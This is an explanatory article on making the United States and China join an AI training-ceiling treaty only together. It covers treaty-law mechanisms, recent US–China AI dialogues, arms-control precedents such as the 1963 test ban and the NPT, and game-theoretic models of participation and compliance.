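# Making the United States and China join an AI treaty only together: the logic, the commitment problems and the arms-control record

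## The proposal that the United States and China bind themselves only together

A mutual accession condition is a rule, or a declared position, under which a treaty binds one state only if a named rival also joins. In the debate about limits on advanced AI, the rivals are the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems. As of December 2026, no treaty between them limits AI development, and neither government is known to have offered one on these terms.

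A treaty could, for example, limit training runs, the computations in which developers build AI models from data over weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Suppose it required each government to forbid runs on its territory that exceed a fixed number of arithmetical operations, starting on the day both had ratified. If Washington ratified in September and Beijing the following January, American companies could go on training at any scale until January. If Beijing never ratified, the limit would never take effect. A government willing to accept the limit alongside its rival could therefore ratify early without the risk of being the only one bound.

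### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains most of the relevant rules. For most important treaties, signing does not yet oblige a state to do what the text requires. Under Article 18 of the Convention, the state must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. Lawyers could argue over whether a burst of very large training runs between signature and ratification would breach that duty.

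Ratification is a state's final consent to a treaty, given after signature and usually after approval at home. A state that never signed can consent by accession instead, although in the phrase "mutual accession condition" the word "accession" means joining by any route. A legislature's vote has no effect abroad until the state formally communicates its consent. In a treaty with many members, each state does this by depositing its document of ratification or accession with an official keeper, the depositary, which is often the UN Secretary-General. Two states acting alone usually exchange documents.

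A treaty enters into force when it begins to bind the states that have joined it. The treaty itself normally specifies when this happens. If it doesn't, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties delays entry into force until all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. The training-run ceiling depends on a clause that specifies when the treaty enters into force.

The Vienna Convention's own membership shows why the steps for joining a treaty matter. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. China acceded in 1997 without having signed it. The Convention therefore binds China as a treaty but not the United States, though American governments have accepted many of its rules as customary law.

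Arms-control treaties also commonly let a member withdraw after a period of notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. With a three-month clause, either government in the example could free its developers by giving notice and waiting three months. The treaty would then end for both, so the rival would not stay bound alone, but a government that had prepared for the exit would resume development ahead of one that had not.

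### The objection to stopping alone

Vice President JD Vance stated the American objection plainly in May 2025, when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might find themselves subject to Chinese AI. Developers have used the same reasoning against much smaller restraints. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI argued that the race would effectively be over if copyright law kept American companies from training data that Chinese companies could use freely.

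Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in AI talks with China, went further in November 2026. He told CNBC that American laboratories must keep "their substantial lead" because they shield the country from foreign AI (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, raised a different concern, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

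A mutual accession condition answers only some of these objections. Vance worries that a pause would be dangerous if China did not pause too. A treaty that binds neither country until both have ratified it addresses that worry, at least on the day it enters into force. Bessent's argument is harder to answer, because a joint ceiling would hold back the laboratories he counts on for defence. But it would also hold back Chinese laboratories, which weakens his argument. What remains of it holds only if China might cheat or if the danger comes from models that already exist. Kratsios opposes international control as such, so no rule about when the treaty takes effect would answer his objection.

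Chinese officials publicly complain about limits that other countries place on China, and have seldom stated the objection in Vance's form. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, Beijing opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and the use of technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips and had never been money. Washington tightened those controls again on 16 November 2026, three days before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The new rules restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign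 and commerce ministries opposed them.

In Beijing's view, then, a limit on training already exists and applies only to China. A joint ceiling might look like relief from that disadvantage or like a way of making it permanent, depending on how far behind Chinese developers were when it took effect and whether the chip controls stayed in place. China also objects to a settlement made by two powers alone. Asked about the new bilateral dialogue in September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance and that China would also keep talking to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

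### Getting in and keeping to the terms

Political scientists call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem, meaning that both sides would gain from a deal but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it. James Fearon made the idea central to the study of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where he argued that states can fight even when both would prefer an available bargain, because no higher authority can hold them to it. No higher authority could enforce an AI treaty either. Xi and Trump might each sincerely prefer a joint ceiling to an open race and still have no way to guarantee what their laboratories, or their successors, would do three years later.

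The proposal faces two problems that call for different remedies. The participation problem is getting each side to join at all. A government may stay out because it fears being the only one bound, hopes to profit from the other's restraint, or cannot win approval at home. The compliance problem is getting each side to keep the terms after joining. A government may hide a forbidden training run, interpret the ceiling so that its own developers are exempt, or fail to police a company that ignores it.

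In the training-run example, the first problem gives way to the second in January, when Beijing ratifies. Until then, the clause on entry into force protects Washington, which has ratified but has no obligation beyond the weak duty of a signatory. If a data centre on either side starts a run above the ceiling the week after Beijing ratifies, the clause provides no means of detecting or punishing it. The two problems also reinforce each other. A government that expects its rival to cheat has good reason not to ratify, even when the rival is certain to ratify, because it wants the rival's restraint, and ratification is only evidence of an intention. A condition on joining can therefore remove a government's fear of being the only one legally bound and still leave it afraid of being the only one to comply.

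### What the two governments have accepted so far

The United States and China have had several chances to accept AI commitments together, though nearly all of the commitments were non-binding. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced three declarations.

| Instrument | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | None | Endorsed | Endorsed |
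| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | None | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, opened September 2024 | Treaty | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory |
| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | None | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear use, Lima, November 2024 | None | Agreed | Agreed |
| Paris summit statement on AI, February 2025 | None | Declined | Endorsed |
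| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | None | Declined | Declined |

The only treaty in the table is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence or limit AI training. The United States helped to negotiate it and signed it under President Joe Biden, but has not ratified it. China took no part in the negotiations, so it could join only by invitation after the convention had entered into force. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, but does not require either the United States or China to join.

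The United States and China both endorsed the broad declaration on military AI at The Hague, but only the United States endorsed the more detailed Seoul text, and neither signed in A Coruña, where 35 of the 85 countries present did. None of these texts was binding, so fear of being bound without the other does not explain the refusals well. They may owe more to changes of government in Washington or to dislike of the wording, and a joint-entry rule would not solve either problem.

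In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest agreement the United States and China have reached on AI and weapons. It covers only one decision, which neither government had announced plans to hand to a machine, and it includes no inspections or complaints procedure, so it probably required little of either side.

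The United States and China had little history of talks on AI before 2026. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which produced no joint statement. A new series of talks began in September 2026 as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman, who said the two sides held their first AI dialogue under that mechanism at the eighth round of trade consultations. Xi made a state visit to Washington days later. A White House fact sheet released with the visit, quoted by Stan, announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, as well as a bilateral channel for incidents. It scheduled the next exchange for no later than November. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, while Chinese officials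 call the talks the China-US AI Dialogue.

Even a hotline for AI incidents raises questions about compliance. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it remained unclear what would count as an incident and what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first need a system obliging its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on the agenda for the November dialogue, that the channel could not rest on a spoken promise. It said the two sides should settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information,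 and what would follow if one of them failed to report.

The September arrangement is a dialogue rather than a treaty, which the Vienna Convention defines as a written agreement between states governed by international law. Its published terms commit the two governments to meet, exchange views and keep a line open. They set no limit on any AI system, so either government could let the meetings lapse without breaking a legal duty to limit its AI. Neither has anything to ratify or deposit. Bessent described nothing more demanding in a speech on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes him as expecting an exchange of "best practices" for testing advanced models before release.

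The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced a further understanding, though its weight is uncertain. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes well beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions preventing AI safety risks and keeping the technology under human control, but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge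 of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China to lead, and reports that he gave no details about the guardrails' content or timing. Seven weeks earlier, The Star had run the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A Chinese negotiator would have reason to ask which position Trump would hold by the time of a ratification vote.

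It is not known whether the exchange due by November took place, and no published result has been found. A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should take up next, still described the exchange on 24 November as set for that month. The Taiwanese outlet udn, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as 27 November and reported that the two teams had held several rounds of contact over the agenda and the participants.

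## Legal ways to make states join at the same time

The ceiling on training runs would bind the United States and China on the same day because the treaty's text requires both to ratify before it enters into force. Drafters could get a similar result by putting the condition in an understanding about dates, a reservation or a different treaty. The choice determines which governments can delay the treaty and what happens if one of them withdraws.

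### Six forms

The strictest rule delays entry into force until every signatory has ratified. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used it for five powers. The default rule in Article 24 of the Vienna Convention is nearly the same but counts the states that negotiated the text, whether or not they signed. The strictest rule suits small groups, because if forty governments signed the AI ceiling, any one of them could keep it from ever binding the United States and China by not ratifying.

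A treaty can instead make its entry into force depend on ratification by particular states, its required parties. The text may list them, as the 1996 test-ban treaty lists 44, or identify them by a role such as "depositary". By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications from any states, and a threshold of that kind does not guarantee that a particular rival will join.

If a treaty has only two parties, they can exchange their instruments of ratification so that both become bound at the same time. Neither can end up joining alone, but the process can take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, in July 1974 but did not exchange ratifications until December 1990. Under the treaty's text, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1974), either party can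 withdraw on six months' notice.

In a coordinated deposit, governments agree outside the treaty to deposit their instruments on the same day, as Washington and Beijing did with the Paris Agreement in 2016. No clause requires this, so a government that fails to deposit its instrument breaks no law. Two rivals who want to join an existing treaty together may have little else to rely on, because its conditions for entry into force have already been met.

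A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the treaty's effect on itself. A state that makes a reciprocity reservation joins at once but owes the treaty's duties only to states that are also bound, or only to those that comply. This condition applies for as long as the treaty lasts and does not affect when the treaty starts.

The last form is linkage to a different treaty. A government withholds its final consent to one agreement until another state joins a second one. In 1992, Russia made its final consent to START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear arms, conditional on Ukraine joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

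| Form | Whom it protects | Who can block | If one side later leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every signatory must ratify | All signatories | Any signatory | The others normally stay bound |
| Named states must ratify | The named states, and anyone who joins early | Any named state | The others normally stay bound |
| Exchange between two parties | Both | Either | The treaty ends |
| Coordinated deposit | Both, while the understanding holds | Nobody in law; either can miss the date | The treaty's ordinary rules apply |
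| Reciprocity reservation | The state that makes it | Nobody | Its duty toward the leaver ends |
| Linkage to another treaty | The state that sets the link | The state whose entry it awaits | The link lapses unless the text preserves it |

A treaty that needs both rivals to enter into force does not necessarily need both to stay in force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number required for entry into force. If an AI treaty with twenty members named the United States and China as required parties, and the United States withdrew in the third year, China would remain bound until it had served out its own notice period. Drafters who also want the two countries to leave together have to write a second clause.

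### The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Under Article III, the treaty could take effect only after the three "original parties" (the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) had all ratified it and deposited their ratification documents (Hansard, 1963).

The test ban treaty could enter into force only once the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all ratified it, and it needed no other ratifications. The three signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963. The UK government's *Banning nuclear tests 1963 Status list* shows that Britain and the United States both deposited their ratifications on 10 October. The treaty entered into force the same day, 66 days after it was signed (Centre for International Law, *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*,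 1963).

The clause protected the three only from one another. Neither France nor China signed, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes. China exploded its first bomb above ground a year later, and France continued atmospheric testing until 1974. The three accepted this, presumably because each cared most about the other side's tests in the Cold War. An AI treaty that named only the United States and China would rest on a similar judgement that each cares more about the other's developers than about those in other countries.

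The three original parties also kept a veto over amendments after the treaty entered into force. Article II, in the text held by the National Archives, requires any amendment to be approved by a majority of all members, including all three original parties. In 1988 six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed extending the ban to underground tests. They gathered enough support to force a conference, which met in 1991 but did not amend the treaty, because the United States and the United Kingdom opposed the change and either could have blocked it alone.

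Leaving the treaty is simpler than joining it, because any member may withdraw on three months' notice under the usual supreme-interests clause. If the Soviet Union had left in 1965, the treaty would still have bound the United States and Britain, and each would have had to give its own notice before it could lawfully test in the atmosphere again.

### How Washington and Moscow joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty

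The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, required both particular states and a minimum number of others to join before it entered into force. Its three depositaries, again the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, and 40 other signatories had to ratify it and deposit their instruments of ratification.

Five months later the CIA's *Prospects for the Nonproliferation Treaty* (1968) counted 83 signatures and four ratifications. Britain was the only one of the three depositaries to have ratified. Going early carried no legal risk, because the treaty could not bind Britain until the other two had also ratified, but few other states followed its example. The CIA judged that the main countries that had not signed would probably put off a decision until the United States ratified, that Pakistan would not join without India, and that Chile was waiting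 for Argentina and Brazil. The treaty contained none of these conditions, but some have lasted, and India and Pakistan still have not joined. Chile joined in 1995, three months after Argentina but three years before Brazil, so its decision depended less on its neighbors than the CIA thought.

Richard Nixon opposed ratification in the autumn of 1968, straight after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. As president, he reversed that position in *Message to the Senate Requesting Advice and Consent to Ratification* (Nixon 1969), and the Senate consented on 13 March 1969 by 83 votes to 15. Even if he had deposited the US instrument of ratification the next day, the treaty would not have bound the United States until Moscow deposited its own.

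Nixon waited instead. On 8 May 1969, Secretary of State William Rogers asked the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to answer an American proposal to ratify jointly, according to a record in the State Department's *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel; Dialogue on the Middle East*. Nixon wanted ceremonies in both capitals, perhaps on worldwide television, and thought that joint action might encourage reluctant non-nuclear countries to sign. That morning in Moscow, Deputy Foreign Minister Vasily Kuznetsov had told the American ambassador that the timing of final Soviet ratification would "greatly depend" on whether states able to build a bomb, especially West Germany, joined. Washington cabled its embassy the next day that it still thought joint action desirable but planned no further step for the moment.

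The two superpowers had therefore made the date depend on a third government, which Nixon had already decided not to pressure. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 6*, Kissinger (1969) passed on the president's instruction that officials should not press other nations, "in particular the Federal Republic of Germany", to follow the American lead.

West Germany used its signature on the treaty to bargain for a security assurance from the Soviet Union. It worried that Articles 53 and 107 of the UN Charter, wartime provisions on former enemy states, gave Moscow a pretext to intervene in West Germany, so it asked the Soviets to confirm that the Charter's ban on force applied between the two countries. In March 1969 Dobrynin showed Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, a draft reply that promised West Germany its full rights under the treaty but did not address the request about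 force. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (Kissinger, 1969) had an analysis attached for Nixon, which concluded that the Germans "could probably squeeze a few more words out of" the Soviets.

The deadlock broke after West Germany's election that autumn brought in a new chancellor, Willy Brandt, who favoured early signature. On 30 October Dobrynin told Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, that German signature was the only remaining problem and that the two powers could then finish together "with full publicity". But Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council Staff*, warned Kissinger that "if we don't want a detente jamboree the time to stop is now."

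On 24 November 1969 Nixon signed the American instrument of ratification in Washington at about 11 a.m., and Nikolai Podgorny, the Soviet head of state, signed the Soviet one in Moscow at the same time, about 7 p.m. there. Time's *Improving the Atmosphere* attributed the delay to the Americans waiting for the Soviets, who were waiting for the West Germans. West Germany signed four days later. According to the Wilson Center's *State Department Telegram 199360 to US Embassy Bonn* (1969), Rogers used the occasion to state the American understanding that the Charter gave no right to intervene unilaterally by force in West Germany. This gave Bonn some of the reassurance that the Soviet draft had left out.

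The two signatures did not yet bind anyone. In his *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification* that day, Nixon hoped that "the necessary number of additional states" would soon ratify. The State Department telegram (1969) reported 93 signatures and 22 deposited ratifications. Britain's was one of the 22, so the treaty still needed deposits from the two superpowers and from 19 more of the forty other states required.

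Washington and Moscow held their signed instruments for another fourteen weeks. The Nixon Foundation's *President Nixon and Non-Proliferation* (2016) recounts that both deposited them in all three capitals on 5 March 1970, when enough other governments had deposited theirs. The treaty entered into force that day, and Nixon declared it the law of the land in *Remarks at a Ceremony Marking the Ratification and Entry Into Force* (1970).

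The episode shows that hostile governments can coordinate their steps to the hour when they want to, but it is weaker evidence for a mutual accession condition than it first appears. A clause in the treaty already kept either government from being bound without the other, so the timing added only ceremony and perhaps some momentum, and it meant waiting almost a year after the Senate's vote. The treaty also required little of the two governments, mainly that they keep nuclear weapons out of other countries' hands, which both already wanted to do. A training ceiling, by contrast, would restrain the same governments that were waiting for each other to join.

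Moscow also settled for less than it had asked for. In May, Kuznetsov spoke of West German accession, but by October Moscow would accept a signature. West Germany did not ratify until May 1975, so for five years the treaty bound the Soviet Union while West Germany, the country whose restraint Moscow most wanted, had only signed.

### Reservations to the Geneva Protocol

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It took effect for each state when that state deposited its ratification, and it did not require any particular state or a minimum number of states to join first. Governments that feared having to fight under a one-sided ban protected themselves with reservations.

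France ratified in 1926 with two conditions, and Britain and the Soviet Union soon adopted substantially the same ones. The Protocol would bind France only toward other parties, and it would cease to bind France toward any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, failed to respect the ban. The People's Republic of China declared in 1952 that it would observe the Protocol as long as the other parties did too. The United States signed in 1925 but ratified only in 1975, after long disagreement over whether the ban covered tear gas and herbicides. The State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* lists President Gerald Ford's decision on the Protocol under those two subjects. The US reservation is narrower than the French one. If an enemy violates the Protocol, the reservation ends the US duty toward that enemy, but only for chemical weapons.

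France became a party to the 1925 Geneva Protocol on the day it deposited its ratification, whatever Germany or Britain did, so the conditions that states attached in their reservations never affected when they joined. The reservations turned a ban on using gas into a promise not to use it first, so every army still had a reason to stockpile it. Several governments have since withdrawn their reservations, partly because later agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention also ban possession.

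It is hard to say whether the reservations restrained anyone. The main European armies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. But the United States, which was not a party, also held back, and President Franklin Roosevelt promised in 1943 that it would use such weapons only if its enemies used them first. Fear of retaliation is enough to explain both cases. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China, which had little ability to retaliate in kind.

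A reciprocity reservation would suit a ceiling on AI training less well than a ban on gas weapons, because responding to a violation would take longer. An army with stockpiled gas shells could answer a gas attack within days. A government that discovered a forbidden training run could immediately lift the ceiling for its own developers, but their run would still take weeks or months, and the rival's might already have finished.

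### Duties before entry and after a breach

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties fills some of the gaps these forms leave. It took effect in 1980, too late to govern the treaties of the 1920s and 1960s.

Under Article 18, a state that has only signed a treaty can end its duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose by making clear that it will not join. A state that has ratified remains under the duty while it waits for entry into force, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed". The Convention gives no figure for undue delay. The four months between the two ratifications in the training-run example would probably not count, but after five years Washington could reasonably claim that it was no longer bound.

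The strongest complaint under this duty would be against a government that rushed through one enormous run in December to gain the capability the ceiling was meant to prevent. An ordinary run slightly above the limit would be harder to challenge, since the parties chose to let the limit start later. If a run began in December and was still going in January, lawyers could dispute whether the operations performed in December counted toward the ceiling. Under Article 28, a treaty does not normally apply to acts completed before it entered into force, but this run would not have been complete by then. A carefully drafted treaty would include a rule for runs in progress.

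Governments that do not want to wait can use Article 25, which lets them apply all or part of a treaty provisionally if the text provides for it or the negotiating states agree. They then carry out the treaty's actual terms, a much heavier commitment than the duty in Article 18. Provisional application can last for decades. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main post-war trade treaty, was applied this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, a government can easily end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. Washington and Beijing could start applying the ceiling together on the day they signed, but either could stop without the notice period that a treaty in force would normally require.

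Once a treaty is in force, Article 60 governs material breach, which it defines as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The injured party can suspend or end a two-party treaty, but its rights are narrower when the treaty has more members. The remaining parties can then suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any innocent party can also suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". The drafters had disarmament treaties in mind when they wrote this last rule, and it would suit a training ceiling because each member's willingness to stay under the limit depends on the others doing so.

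The release is slower than under the French reservation to the Geneva Protocol, which took effect automatically when an enemy broke the ban. Under Article 65, a state that invokes a breach must notify the other parties and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. If Washington accused Beijing of a forbidden training run and Beijing denied it, the ordinary procedure would keep American developers under the ceiling for longer than some runs last.

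## How a mutual condition changes each side's choice

Whatever its legal form, a mutual accession condition rests on the argument that both governments would rather have both countries bound than neither, but each fears being bound alone. On this argument, the condition removes that fear, so each can agree to join, and both comply once the treaty binds them.

Most objections to the proposal deny one of these premises. A government well ahead in AI may prefer an open race to joint restraint, and one that prefers restraint today may change its mind as the balance of power shifts. A secret training run would violate the assumption that both countries comply. If a new administration quietly prepares its laboratories for withdrawal, the other country again risks holding back alone, this time after the treaty has taken effect. A government that accepts every premise can also use its veto to hold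 out for better terms, because the argument shows only that joining is better than having no treaty, not that a government should accept the first treaty offered.

### Joining with and without the condition

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a game in which two countries each choose whether to pause advanced AI development or push ahead. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split equally if they make the same choice. A catastrophe would wipe out all this value. Its probability is 10% if neither country pushes ahead, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Pushing ahead costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

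| Outcome for one country | Value without catastrophe | Chance of no catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered breakout | 5 | 80% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Mutual restraint | 3 | 90% | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Race | 3 | 60% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Restraint alone | 1 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An unanswered breakout is an advance that the rival fails to match in time. Gan concedes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, so the payoffs can only illustrate an argument. The payoffs are also the same for both countries, although a leader and a follower would probably value the outcomes differently.

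Suppose first that the treaty has no mutual condition and binds each country as soon as it joins. Assume for now that a country that joins complies and one that stays out pushes ahead with AI development. In each cell, the American payoff comes first.

| No condition | China joins | China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| United States joins | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| United States stays out | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

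If China joins, the United States gets 2.5 by joining and 3.2 by staying out. If China stays out, the United States gets 0.6 by joining and 1.0 by staying out. Staying out is better either way, and China faces the same numbers, so neither joins and each gets 1.0, when each would have got 2.5 if both had joined. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

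Vance feared the outcome worth 0.6. Removing that outcome would not be enough to make Washington join, because it would stay out to get 3.2 even if it were certain that Beijing would join.

The mutual condition changes both numbers. If only one country joins, the treaty binds neither, and the two go on racing.

| With the condition | China joins | China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| United States joins | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.0, 1.0 |
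| United States stays out | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Under a mutual condition, neither government can end up restrained alone or gain from the other's restraint by staying out. A country that joins gets 2.5 if the other also joins and 1.0 if it doesn't. Staying out always gives it 1.0, so joining is never worse.

Mutual refusal is still an equilibrium, an outcome that neither side can improve by changing only its own choice. If Beijing stays out, Washington gets 1.0 whether or not it joins, so it gains nothing by joining. But this equilibrium is fragile, because if Washington sees even a 10% chance that Beijing will join, joining is worth 1.15 on average, against 1.0 for staying out. The equilibrium is more stable if joining involves a loss whether or not Beijing ratifies, such as the political capital a president uses on a Senate vote. If that loss were worth 0.3, joining would make sense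 only if the chance of Beijing joining were above 20%.

It helps if the two countries decide in turn. In the training-run example, Washington ratified in September, and Beijing knew this when it decided in January. Beijing would get 2.5 by joining and 1.0 by staying out, so it joined, and Washington could foresee this when it ratified. Without the condition, Beijing would have got 3.2 by staying out after Washington ratified. Real governments don't always act so readily. Washington and Moscow delayed over the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because of West Germany, a third country that a two-country table leaves out.

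### When joining does not guarantee restraint

The analysis so far assumes that every country that joins the treaty complies with it. Without that assumption, each government must also decide, once the treaty is in force, whether to comply or push ahead in secret. If nobody detects or punishes cheating, the payoffs are those of the table without the condition, with "complies" in place of "joins". Cheating gives a government 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival complies, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival cheats. Both governments therefore cheat, and each gets 1.0, the same as with no treaty.

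Joining is then no longer safe for a government that intends to comply. It does better by joining than by refusing only if the chance that its rival also complies is above 0.4/1.9, or about 21%. Joining remains free of risk for a government that intends to cheat, since it gets at least 1.0 and perhaps 3.2. The condition therefore makes joining attractive to governments whether or not they intend to comply, so a rival's ratification is weak evidence that it will. The game theorist Robert Aumann made the related point in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that a listener learns nothing from a promise to cooperate if the speaker would want it believed whatever the speaker planned to do.

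Gan's model already contains a mutual condition, because if either country refuses the agreement, both return to the race. Cooperation depends on costly monitoring that deters a secret advance. Even with monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium after both countries have accepted the agreement.

Effort spent on getting parties to join an agreement can come at the expense of compliance. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, simulated 100 firms that met in pairs and tended to imitate more successful firms. Two firms did best if they adopted different technologies, and they could agree in advance to do so, with the firm that took the more profitable technology compensating the other. An institution with a fixed budget could reward firms for making the agreement or for keeping it. When one technology was far more profitable, coordination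 fell steadily as the share of the reward money spent on joining rose, and it approached zero when most of the money was spent that way, probably because rewards for signing also attract firms that don't intend to keep the agreement. The simulation concerns firms sharing a market, so it is only suggestive about governments, but it is a reason to doubt that a treaty with generous rewards for ratifying and little money for inspections would work.

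### When a breakout is worth less than restraint

Now suppose an unanswered breakout is worth only 2.0, perhaps because the country attempting it might lose control of its own system. The other payoffs stay the same, and the treaty again has no mutual condition.

| No condition, breakout worth 2.0 | China joins | China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| United States joins | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 2.0 |
| United States stays out | 2.0, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

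This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to show restraint if it is confident that the other will too. The United States now does better by joining if China joins, and it stays out only if it expects China to stay out.

Let *p* be the chance the United States gives China of joining, and assume again that countries keep their word. For the United States, joining is worth 2.5*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), and staying out is worth 2.0*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*). Joining is better when 0.5*p* is greater than 0.4(1 − *p*), which means that *p* must be above 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. Two governments that both want restraint could therefore stay out if each puts the other's chance of joining at 40%.

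With the condition, staying out is worth 1.0 and joining is worth 1.0 + 1.5*p*, so joining is better if there is any chance that the rival will join. The condition is also more useful here than in the prisoner's dilemma because the treaty can hold after entry. A government that expects its rival to comply gets 2.5 by complying and 2.0 by cheating, so it does better by complying even if nobody would punish cheating.

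After both governments join, though, the 44% threshold applies again, as the minimum confidence each needs that the other will comply. With less confidence than that, a government does better by cheating, because if its rival cheats, complying gets it 0.6 instead of 1.0. Ratification adds little confidence, because a government set on pushing ahead would also ratify. It gets 2.0 if its rival complies and only 1.0 if the two race. In this game, inspections may therefore matter more for reassuring each side than for any punishment they lead to.

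### Minimum participation and conditional offers

Economists have long studied a similar device in environmental treaties, many of which take effect only after a minimum number of countries ratify. The problem in these treaties is free-riding. Suppose ten countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 4 to every country, including the one that makes it. A country that cuts alone loses 6, but if all ten cut, each gains 30.

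In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in an environmental treaty if each could leave freely and the remaining members then did what was best for them as a group. In the example, the answer is three. With three members, each gains 2. If one leaves, the other two stop cutting because two cuts are worth only 8 to each of them, so no member gains by leaving. With four members, each gains 6, but one that leaves gains 12 from the other three's cuts. In Barrett's model, treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation would achieve little more than each country acting alone.

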